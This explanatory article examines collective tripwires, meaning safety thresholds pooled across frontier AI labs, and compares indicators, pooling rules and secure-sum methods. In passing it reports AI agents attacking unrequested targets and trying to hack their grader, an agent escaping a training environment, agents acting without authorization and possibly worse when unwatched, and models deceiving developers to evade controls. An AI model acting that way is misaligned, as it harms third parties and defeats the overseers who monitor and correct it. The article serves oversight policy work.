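# Collective tripwires for AI: thresholds based on risk indicators pooled across developers

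## What a collective tripwire is and how it differs from a single lab's threshold

A collective tripwire is a threshold on a figure pooled across several developers of artificial intelligence (AI). When the pooled figure passes the threshold, every participating developer must act, for instance by slowing its work or adding safeguards, even if it didn't cause the rise. Some fisheries work similarly. Regulators add up the whole fleet's catch, and every boat stops fishing when the total reaches the season's limit. No group of AI companies appears to have such a scheme in force as of early December 2026. Each company has so far set thresholds for its own models, though several company leaders proposed limits shared by all of them in the second half of 2026.

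The companies in question are frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines frontier AI as any highly capable general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under that definition, the frontier moves as models improve. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is far behind in 2026, and a scheme for frontier labs would have to admit new members as they catch up.

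### Thresholds that a lab sets for itself

In September 2023, labs began to publish frontier safety policies, which set out how a lab will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting deployment (the release of a model to users), and eight did so for halting development.

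These policies are built around if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the lab must have certain protections in place before it goes further. One threshold in the Anthropic policy of that time, for example, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability needed stronger security and tighter controls on its use. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes two thresholds in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" is the point at which a model could make extreme harm possible if released without further safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" then determines whether the lab may go on once the safeguards are in place. Because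 the lab sets both in advance, it has less reason to spend on protections too early and less room to delay them when the capability arrives.

A threshold of this kind is a single-lab threshold, however it is worded, because the lab applies it to its own models and it binds only that lab. The law has mostly followed the same pattern. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish the thresholds it uses for its own frontier models, and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, each signatory defines risk tiers for each model.

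Koessler and colleagues also distinguish three types of threshold by what they measure. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Compute is easy to measure, and to forecast before training, but it is a poor proxy for danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, which tracks danger better. A risk threshold is a direct limit on the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. Aviation and nuclear power have long had such limits. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat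 a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk thresholds are the right tool in principle, because risk is what people care about, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions.

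The choice of threshold type matters more once several labs are involved, because the three types combine differently. The compute used in five labs' training runs can be summed, and probabilities of harm can be combined using the rules of probability. Capabilities do not add up in any obvious sense, since five models that each fall just short of being able to help someone build a weapon do not make one model that can.

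### Why a lab's own limit can be too little

Suppose that five labs each run a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, well within the 2% limit each has set for itself. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one lab causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 - 0.99^5 = 4.9%, more than twice what any lab had judged acceptable for itself. Over ten years at that rate, the risk is about 40%. To hold the industry to 2% a year, each of the five labs would have to stay near 0.4%, and with twenty labs each would have to stay near 0.1%. No lab can work out its share without knowing how many others there are and how much risk they run.

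The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. If five labs each have a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one must lie between 1% (they all fail together or not at all) and 5% (no two ever fail in the same year). Independence puts it close to the top of that range. A common cause of failure, such as a flaw in a training method that all five use, lowers it. If about half of each lab's 1% comes from a shared flaw and half from causes of its own, the industry's risk is roughly 1 - 0.995^6, or 3.0%. But the shared flaw raises the chance of several catastrophes in one year from about 0.1% under independence to above 0.5%, because it would affect all five labs at once.

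This weakens the simplest argument for pooling. If the labs' failures all had a single common cause, the industry's risk would be 1%, and a lab's own limit would cover it. But the labs' estimates can also miss a common cause. Suppose all five labs rely on the same kind of test, and it misses two-thirds of the risk. Each lab then reports a 1% risk when its true risk is 3%, and the industry's true risk is 1 - 0.97^5 = 14.1%. Combining the reported probabilities would not reveal the error, because they all contain it, but counting actual incidents across the labs might.

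There is some reason to take shared causes seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and argues that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. Similar incidents would be expected if there were a common cause, but they do not prove that there is one.

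Total incidents are also the clearest example of an indicator that can reveal something no single lab could learn from its own record. Suppose a type of incident happens at each of five labs once every five years on average. A lab that has one this year learns little from it, since the chance of at least one was 18% anyway. But if the causes are independent, the chance that all five labs have one in the same year is only about 1 in 5,000. If that happens, it is sensible to conclude that the underlying rate has risen or that something links the incidents.

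The field's overall speed is harder to see from inside one company. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than anyone can understand or control them, while competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides some data on speed for a single lab: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents working there, and how it divides its computing power. Measuring the whole field's speed would require the same data from every lab, using the same definitions, and labs have reasons to withhold it. METR, an outside evaluator, published its main conclusions on risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October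 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

Another problem is the baseline labs use to measure risk. Many measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a new model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, including other companies' models. Each release then raises the baseline for the next. Several models may together add a great deal of risk even though each adds too little to cross any lab's threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep." A collective tripwire can only tighten limits on other labs when one lab lapses, but as of June 2025, the policies of the Forum's members mostly allowed such a lapse to loosen them. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparable system without comparable protections, provided that it confirmed no meaningful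 increase in overall risk, announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. Anthropic had a similar clause, and Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

### Common limit, single-failure trigger, collective tripwire

Proposals for joint restraint among labs tend to conflate three different designs. Under a common limit, several labs adopt the same threshold, but each is measured and bound separately. Under a single-failure trigger, if one lab fails an evaluation (a test for dangerous capabilities), the others must pause too. Under a collective tripwire, all the labs must act when a pooled indicator, a single figure computed from all their data, passes its threshold.

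To see the difference, suppose each of the five imaginary labs has a risk limit of 2% and fails its evaluation if it exceeds that limit. Suppose also that the tripwire is set at an industry-wide risk of 5% and that the labs' risks are independent.

| Situation | Industry's risk | Common limit | Single-failure trigger | Collective tripwire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five labs at 1% | 4.9% | Nobody acts | Nobody acts | Nobody acts |
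| One lab at 2.5%, four at 1% | 6.3% | That lab acts | All five act | All five act |
| All five labs at 1.5% | 7.3% | Nobody acts | Nobody acts | All five act |
| One lab at 2.5%, four at 0.5% | 4.4% | That lab acts | All five act | Nobody acts |

A collective tripwire is meant for the case of five labs at 1.5%, where risk has risen by half at every lab but no lab has broken a rule. In the last row, one lab has gone past what anybody considers safe, but the pooled figure stays below its threshold because the other four are cautious. A collective tripwire would therefore have to be added to single-lab thresholds, since replacing them with it would be worse than the current system.

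The difference between the last two designs depends on the pooling formula. If the pooled indicator is the highest figure that any lab reports, it crosses the threshold exactly when at least one lab's figure does, so the tripwire is a single-failure trigger. Any other formula lets several moderate figures together cross the threshold, or lets low figures offset a high one.

### Coordinated pausing, a single-failure trigger in detail

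*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a five-step scheme in which a single failure is the trigger. First, developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, manipulating people or helping to develop biological weapons. Second, when a model fails, its developer pauses further training and deployment of that model and similar ones, access to similar models already on the market, and publication of related research.

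In the third step, the other developers learn of the failure from the developer itself, a public announcement or a third party, and pause the same activities for their own similar models. In the fourth step, during the pause, the developer of the failed model isolates it, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and puts controls around its use. The other labs take corresponding measures where needed. In the fifth step, the paused activities resume once a safety threshold has been reached. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the danger threshold, so a model may have to pass harder and more varied tests to end a pause than the ones that started it.

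Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of the scheme, based on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or law. The versions differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

| Version | Who runs the evaluations | Who tells the other labs | Who checks compliance | Who decides on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Labs, outside testers or both | Labs publish their results | Nobody formally; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each lab for itself |
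| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The lab whose model failed | The other labs, with contractual penalties | The labs together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all labs | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett regard voluntary pausing as a stopgap. A contract is firmer, but a lab could still pay the penalty and continue, and an agreement among competitors to stop work may conflict with antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor version the most promising in the near term, as a compromise between what would be good for society and what labs might accept. They think the law should eventually require pausing. They note that the expected benefits are supported by plausible reasoning but not by empirical evidence.

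Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous a model must be to fail, or which models count as "similar" to a failed one. Similarity determines which models the pause covers, so a lab whose model has a different architecture or different training data could easily argue that it should be allowed to continue. A collective tripwire largely avoids this dispute because the obligation applies to every member, whatever its models are like.

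The incentives differ too. With a single-failure trigger, any lab's failure stops everyone, so each lab has a reason to help the others pass their tests. But this also gives each lab a way to stop its rivals. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading lab might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that a lagging one might want a pause to catch up. When the indicator is a sum or a mean, one lab's figure usually moves it only part of the way to the threshold, so each lab has less power to stop the others and less sense that the outcome depends on it.

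### The parts of a collective tripwire

In a hypothetical example, five labs each count, every quarter, the cases in which one of their AI agents took a serious action that nobody had authorized. This count is the indicator. An independent office applies the pooling rule, which is to add up the five counts. The trigger is a total above ten. An outside panel, the certifier, checks the reports and decides whether the total has passed ten. If the panel confirms that it has, the response is that each lab stops using its newest model to help build the next one. The release condition is that the total stays below five for two consecutive quarters, at which point the stop ends.

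A flaw in any one part can make the whole tripwire fail. If labs define the indicator differently, the total is meaningless. If the pooling rule uses a mean instead of a sum, adding a careful sixth lab lowers the pooled figure even though no lab has become safer. The trigger needs a measuring period as well as a number, because ten cases in a quarter is a higher rate than ten in a year. Without a certifier, each lab would judge for itself whether it had to stop, and the lab with the most to lose would have the strongest motive to find an error in the data.

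After a collective crossing, a lab with a clean record may still be unable to resume because the total also depends on four companies it does not control, whereas a lab that crosses only its own threshold can resume by fixing its own model. The gap between ten and five in the example keeps the labs from stopping and restarting every time the figure moves slightly above or below the threshold. Alaga and Schuett's higher safety threshold has a similar purpose.

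### Where the proposals of 2026 fall

Most of the prominent proposals of 2026 are common limits. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry limits based partly on how well a model predicts text (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes these as limits that labs would adopt individually. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone, so the proposal is a common limit in the strict sense.

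OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Brockman signed on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These are also common limits, since *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want labs to agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each step up. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the same text as a fancy way of setting no limits. That is a fair worry about any threshold that rises whenever a lab declares its safeguards sufficient.

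Under Amodei's September plan, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This is again a common limit, but a limit on the rate of progress could become a collective tripwire if someone measured the rate across the whole field. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes speed limits on using AI to improve AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's current rule binds only itself, while the legal requirement would be a common limit.

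*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. This too is closest to a common limit, with the state setting it. The employees' statement fits none of the designs because in it they ask the US government to support work on tools for pacing but name no threshold.

The preference is understandable because a lab can adopt a common limit without showing its figures to rivals, and it never has to stop because of something a rival did.

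## What to measure and how to pool it across labs

A collective tripwire needs a figure that means the same thing at every lab and that every lab is willing to disclose. No candidate fully meets both conditions. Labs treat their most informative figures as trade secrets, and the few they have published mostly measure different things in different ways.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss was the candidate indicator that labs debated most in late 2026. Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it practices tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and is rewarded for doing well. Pretraining loss measures only how well the model has learned to predict text.

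To compute it, a lab runs the model on text the model hasn't seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of -log p over all the tokens, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2022, has a log-perplexity of about 0.99. In natural logarithms that is a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model was on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

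On November 22, Pachocki (2026) argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a huge body of text. Compressing text and predicting it are the same task, because a model that predicts words better can store them in fewer bits. If new abilities mainly come from better compression, perplexity should give some warning of them, whether people or AI systems did the research. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors more clearly where it stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

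GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI may reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

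Pachocki writes that his common limits would be "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The milestone that lets labs go past a limit might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He also wants shared norms for evaluating such models and for attacking the arguments that they are safe before anyone uses them. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

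Altman and Brockman also chose perplexity in their statement of November 30, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ," as Constantin reports. They would require safeguards before each step up and let the limits loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. They argue that cautious labs fall behind without shared rules, and cite OpenAI as an example. After an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which they say put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They name no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty.

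All of these are common limits, applied to each lab separately. If the limit were 0.70, a lab with a model at 0.69 would have to stop, while a lab with a model at 0.72 could continue. A collective tripwire based on the same measure would need a pooling rule, such as requiring all the labs to stop once three of them have a model below 0.70.

Either design requires scores that mean the same thing at different labs. Current scores don't, partly because labs split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 240. If one lab's software splits the page into 240 tokens and the other's splits it into 300, the losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second model looks far more advanced. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed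 limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference.

The choice of text is a harder problem because OpenAI uses a held-out part of its own codebase and Anthropic uses its own data. Outsiders can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A fair comparison would need a text that no lab had trained on, and someone outside the labs to run every lab's pretrained model on it. Even comparisons within one lab are uncertain. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its held-out sample is small, as thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

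### Anthropic's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, in overall capability. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has three objections to using it as a limit.

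The most important limitation of loss is that it misses whatever reinforcement learning (RL) adds. Anthropic has an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score per model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports how Kaplan compared these scores with OpenAI's published losses. The research group Epoch AI provides an outside check by scoring the same models in its public index, using data published with *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

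| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal score | Epoch AI's public score (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128 (118 to 131) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137 (131 to 139) |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142 (140 to 144) |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147 (144 to 149) |

Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can do but not the most. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet on Epoch's capability scale the step from GPT-4o to o3 is almost twice as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but its whole range of scores lies below o3's. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

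He also thinks labs could easily game the limit by changing how they train, so that the loss gets worse but the finished model is no weaker. For example, a lab might leave some material out of pretraining and teach it later. Zach Stein-Perlman raised the same problem in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim agreed that a lab could trivially sabotage its score on a particular dataset, but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

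Finally, limiting only pretraining would push labs to do more RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments (simulated settings where a model practices) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

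These are good reasons not to use loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose doing that. The evidence for the RL objection also comes from models of 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI was improving its models mostly through RL. thezvi observes that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved greatly since GPT-5.3, so loss may be a better guide to progress in 2026 than it was before. The gaming objection is harder to dismiss because, although OpenAI had no reason to make its past losses look worse, any lab near a binding limit would.

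Kaplan would keep sharing loss data and add three other measures: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the labs would verify the figures. He intends these measures to complement Amodei's proposed waiting period before a lab uses a new model for research. His scheme, too, measures each lab separately. It would give a collective tripwire better inputs, but he proposes no formula for combining them.

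### Capability indices

A capability index is much easier to pool than loss, because anyone can test different labs' released models on the same questions. But a single test doesn't stay useful for long, because it can't distinguish between two models that both score near 0% or both score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining about 40 tests into one scale and placing about 200 models on it.

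The method gives each model a number for its capability and each test a number for its difficulty, much as chess ratings can describe both players and puzzles. Each test also has a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near random guessing while a model's capability is far below the test's difficulty, climbs steeply when the two are about equal, and flattens out near 100% once the model is far ahead. A computer finds the numbers that best fit all the known results. Two models can therefore share a scale even if they never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they took.

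Ho and colleagues suggest using the index as an early warning of AI that rapidly improves itself. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. In real data, Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and RL. OpenAI's loss curve doesn't bend until February 2026. If labs had agreed to act when progress sped up sharply, they might have had to act almost two years earlier using the index than using loss.

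The index inherits the weaknesses of the tests. Labs can optimize a model for particular tests without making it more capable in general, and scores depend on how the testers run the model. The margins of error are also wide. Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, so its data could not show whether the model had passed a threshold of 155. Outsiders can also score only the models they have access to. No other lab had already known about Anthropic's November model for months, and the public knows roughly how capable it is only because Anthropic chose to publish a score.

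### Research done by AI, and oversight of agents

Other indicators describe how a lab works rather than how capable its models are. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic published three measurements of pace in September and described its methods so that other labs could measure the same things. One measurement is how much AI builds the next version of itself. Anthropic put this at 26%, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Leading here goes beyond collaborating with people and includes making consequential decisions, such as the direction of research.

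Estimates of how much AI research AI does depend heavily on the definition. By July, AI-driven work accounted for about 12% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Both measures are reasonable, but averaging one lab's share of code with another's share of computing power would produce a meaningless number.

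The share of work AI does also doesn't translate directly into speed. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its researchers, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

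Outside experts also disagree about how much AI speeds up research. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research, though it wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%, using a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45 and labor includes the work of AI systems. If AI makes researchers more productive, their lab has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and that computing power then causes part of the speed-up. When both inputs double, progress doubles, but the extra computing power accounts for 45% of the growth. Whether a lab had crossed a threshold on the speed-up that AI causes would therefore depend on which model of research the labs had agreed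 to use.

Anthropic's measurement of oversight covers how well people can monitor and intervene in the actions of AI agents on the company's systems. The data are in each lab's internal logs. Labs could, for instance, report the share of agent actions that somebody reviewed, but they would first have to agree on what counts as an action and as a review. A lab that logged only its agents' largest steps might report that it reviewed 95% of actions, yet know less about what its agents were doing than a lab that logged every step and reported 60%.

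### Computing power

Anthropic's remaining measurement, how it divides its computing power, is probably the easiest to verify. Chips are physical objects, and their use leaves records. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how labs could report such figures. Each lab would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, kind of work, user and model. It would then sort the jobs by whether they advance AI capabilities and publish the totals. In the paper's example, a lab spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research when it isn't pacing itself and 20% when it is. Dean and Larsen concede that labs could get around the basic version, but they estimate that with more thorough auditing the error would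 stay at about 6% even if a lab tried hard to cheat.

Deciding which work counts as capabilities research is the contentious part. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that holds up when companies relabel their work to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Counting everything a lab does would be safest, but then a lab could not comply by shifting chips to safety work or to serving customers.

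To pool their data, the labs should report chip-hours instead of percentages. A lab that spends 20% of a million chips on capabilities research uses 200,000 of them, about three times as many as a lab that spends 66% of 100,000. Different chips also need different weights, because new chips do more computation per hour than old ones.

A fixed limit on total chip-hours would permit increasingly capable models as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, the compute allowed under a 2026 limit would achieve as much in 2028 as 36 times that amount did in 2026. Anthropic's experience also suggests that compute needs are falling. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish revealed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, far less than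 outsiders had assumed. Labs would have to lower a compute threshold regularly to keep it tied to the same level of capability.

However, limits on research compute have a clear advantage over limits on finished models, because they would also slow the search for better training methods. If labs may not build a more capable model but may continue their research, they can save up better methods and use them all as soon as the limit lifts. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions this as a weakness of a limit on pretraining.

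### Incident counts

Incidents are the simplest indicator to add up, and they are things that actually went wrong, not things a model might be able to do. But a lab can count only the incidents it notices. Suppose two labs each have 20 serious incidents in a quarter. One has good monitoring and finds 16, while the other finds 5. The lab with better monitoring looks more than three times as dangerous. If the other lab improves its monitoring to the same standard, the total rises from 21 to 32 although nothing has become less safe.

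Labs could partly correct for differences in monitoring by reporting both the number of incidents they found and the share of agent activity they monitored. A lab that finds 16 incidents in 80% of its activity and one that finds five in 25% would both estimate about 20 in total, assuming that incidents are equally common in unmonitored activity. These estimates would be too low if agents behave worse when nobody is watching. Deliberate undercounting would need different remedies.

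### Four ways to pool the same scores

Once the labs agree on an indicator, they still need a rule for pooling their scores. Suppose five labs score 60, 55, 40, 20 and 10 on some measure of risk, where higher is worse, and the first lab then reports 40 instead of 60.

| Pooling rule | True scores | First lab reports 40 | Kind of risk it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 185 | 165 | Harm that accumulates across labs, such as serious incidents |
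| Mean | 37 | 33 | Poor practice across the field, such as weak oversight of agents |
| Maximum | 60 | 55 | Harm that a single model could cause, such as help with a biological weapon |
| Number of labs above 50 | 2 | 1 | The spread of a dangerous capability to several labs |

Adding up the labs' figures suits chip-hours and incidents, because each unit adds to the danger whichever lab it comes from. Adding also approximates the overall probability of catastrophe when the labs' individual probabilities are small and independent. But the total rises whenever an existing lab joins the scheme, even though the world is no more dangerous, so the members would have to reset the threshold each time.

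The mean shows how the typical lab is doing but can hide an extreme one. If all five labs scored 37, the mean would be the same as in the example. For a risk that depends on the worst lab, the members should use the maximum score or, if they are measuring loss, the minimum, because lower loss means a more capable model. Either choice makes the tripwire a single-failure trigger, which one lab can set off alone. Counting the labs past a certain level is more useful when a capability is tolerable in one well-guarded company but much harder to contain once several have it.

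The rules also differ in how much one lab's report can change the result. The first lab's false score lowers the sum and the mean by 11% and the maximum by 8%, and it halves the count. The maximum falls so little because another lab scored 55. If every other lab had scored 40 or below, the same report would lower the maximum by a third. The count changes only when a report crosses the cutoff, so a lab that reports 49 instead of 51 drops out of it, while reporting 52 instead of 60 has no effect.

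No single rule covers every risk, so a scheme could use several indicators with a different rule for each. For example, it might respond to a high total of incidents across all labs, or to three labs passing a certain capability score. Adding triggers leads to more false alarms, because each one is another way to cross a threshold by chance.

### Adding up figures without revealing them

Labs might agree to report a figure if nobody else could see it. Banks have a similar problem because they keep their trading strategies secret, but regulators need to know how much risk the banks are taking together. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2012) shows how financial institutions could compute such totals without giving their individual figures to anyone, even a trusted third party. The paper illustrates the method with the real estate loans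 of three large American banks.

The simplest version is a secure sum. Suppose labs A, B and C had 12, 7 and 5 incidents. Each lab splits its figure into three numbers, called shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 99, then chooses the third so that the last two digits of the total match its figure. Lab A, for example, picks 45 and 81. These add up to 126, so it needs 86 to reach 212, which ends in 12.

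| | Share for lab A | Share for lab B | Share for lab C | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 45 | 81 | 86 | 12 |
| Lab B | 63 | 9 | 35 | 7 |
| Lab C | 28 | 50 | 27 | 5 |
| Total (last two digits) | 36 | 40 | 48 | 24 |

Each lab keeps one of its shares and privately sends one to each of the other two. Lab A now holds 45, 63 and 28, which add up to 136, and it announces the last two digits, 36. Labs B and C do the same and announce 40 and 48. The three announced numbers add up to 124, and the last two digits, 24, are the correct sum of 12, 7 and 5. The method works as long as the true total is below 100, and labs with larger figures can use more digits.

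Lab A learns nothing about lab B's figure from the 63 it received, since B was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99. But A can subtract its own 12 from the total and learn that B and C had 12 incidents between them. If B and C shared their figures with each other, they could work out A's in the same way. The protection therefore improves as more labs take part. It weakens if membership changes, since comparing the totals from before and after a lab joins may reveal that lab's figure.

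The same procedure can give the mean, which is the total divided by the number of labs. It can also count the labs above the cutoff, if those labs enter 1 and the rest enter 0. Finding the maximum, or revealing only whether the total has passed the threshold, takes more complex cryptography.

None of this stops a lab from lying. If lab A enters 2 instead of 12, its shares look just as random, and the total comes out as 14 instead of 24. Secrecy can even make lying safer, because rivals never see the individual figures and so can't spot an implausible one. As a partial remedy, each lab can file a sealed cryptographic record of the figure it entered, which an auditor can later open and compare with the lab's logs.

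### What labs and governments already pool

Labs already pool some information, though without a threshold. In 2025, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and concerning capabilities. The agreement lets one lab warn the others of a new attack, but it doesn't produce a common figure or require labs to act on a warning.

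California's SB 53 comes closer by requiring developers to report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an anonymized, aggregated report every year.

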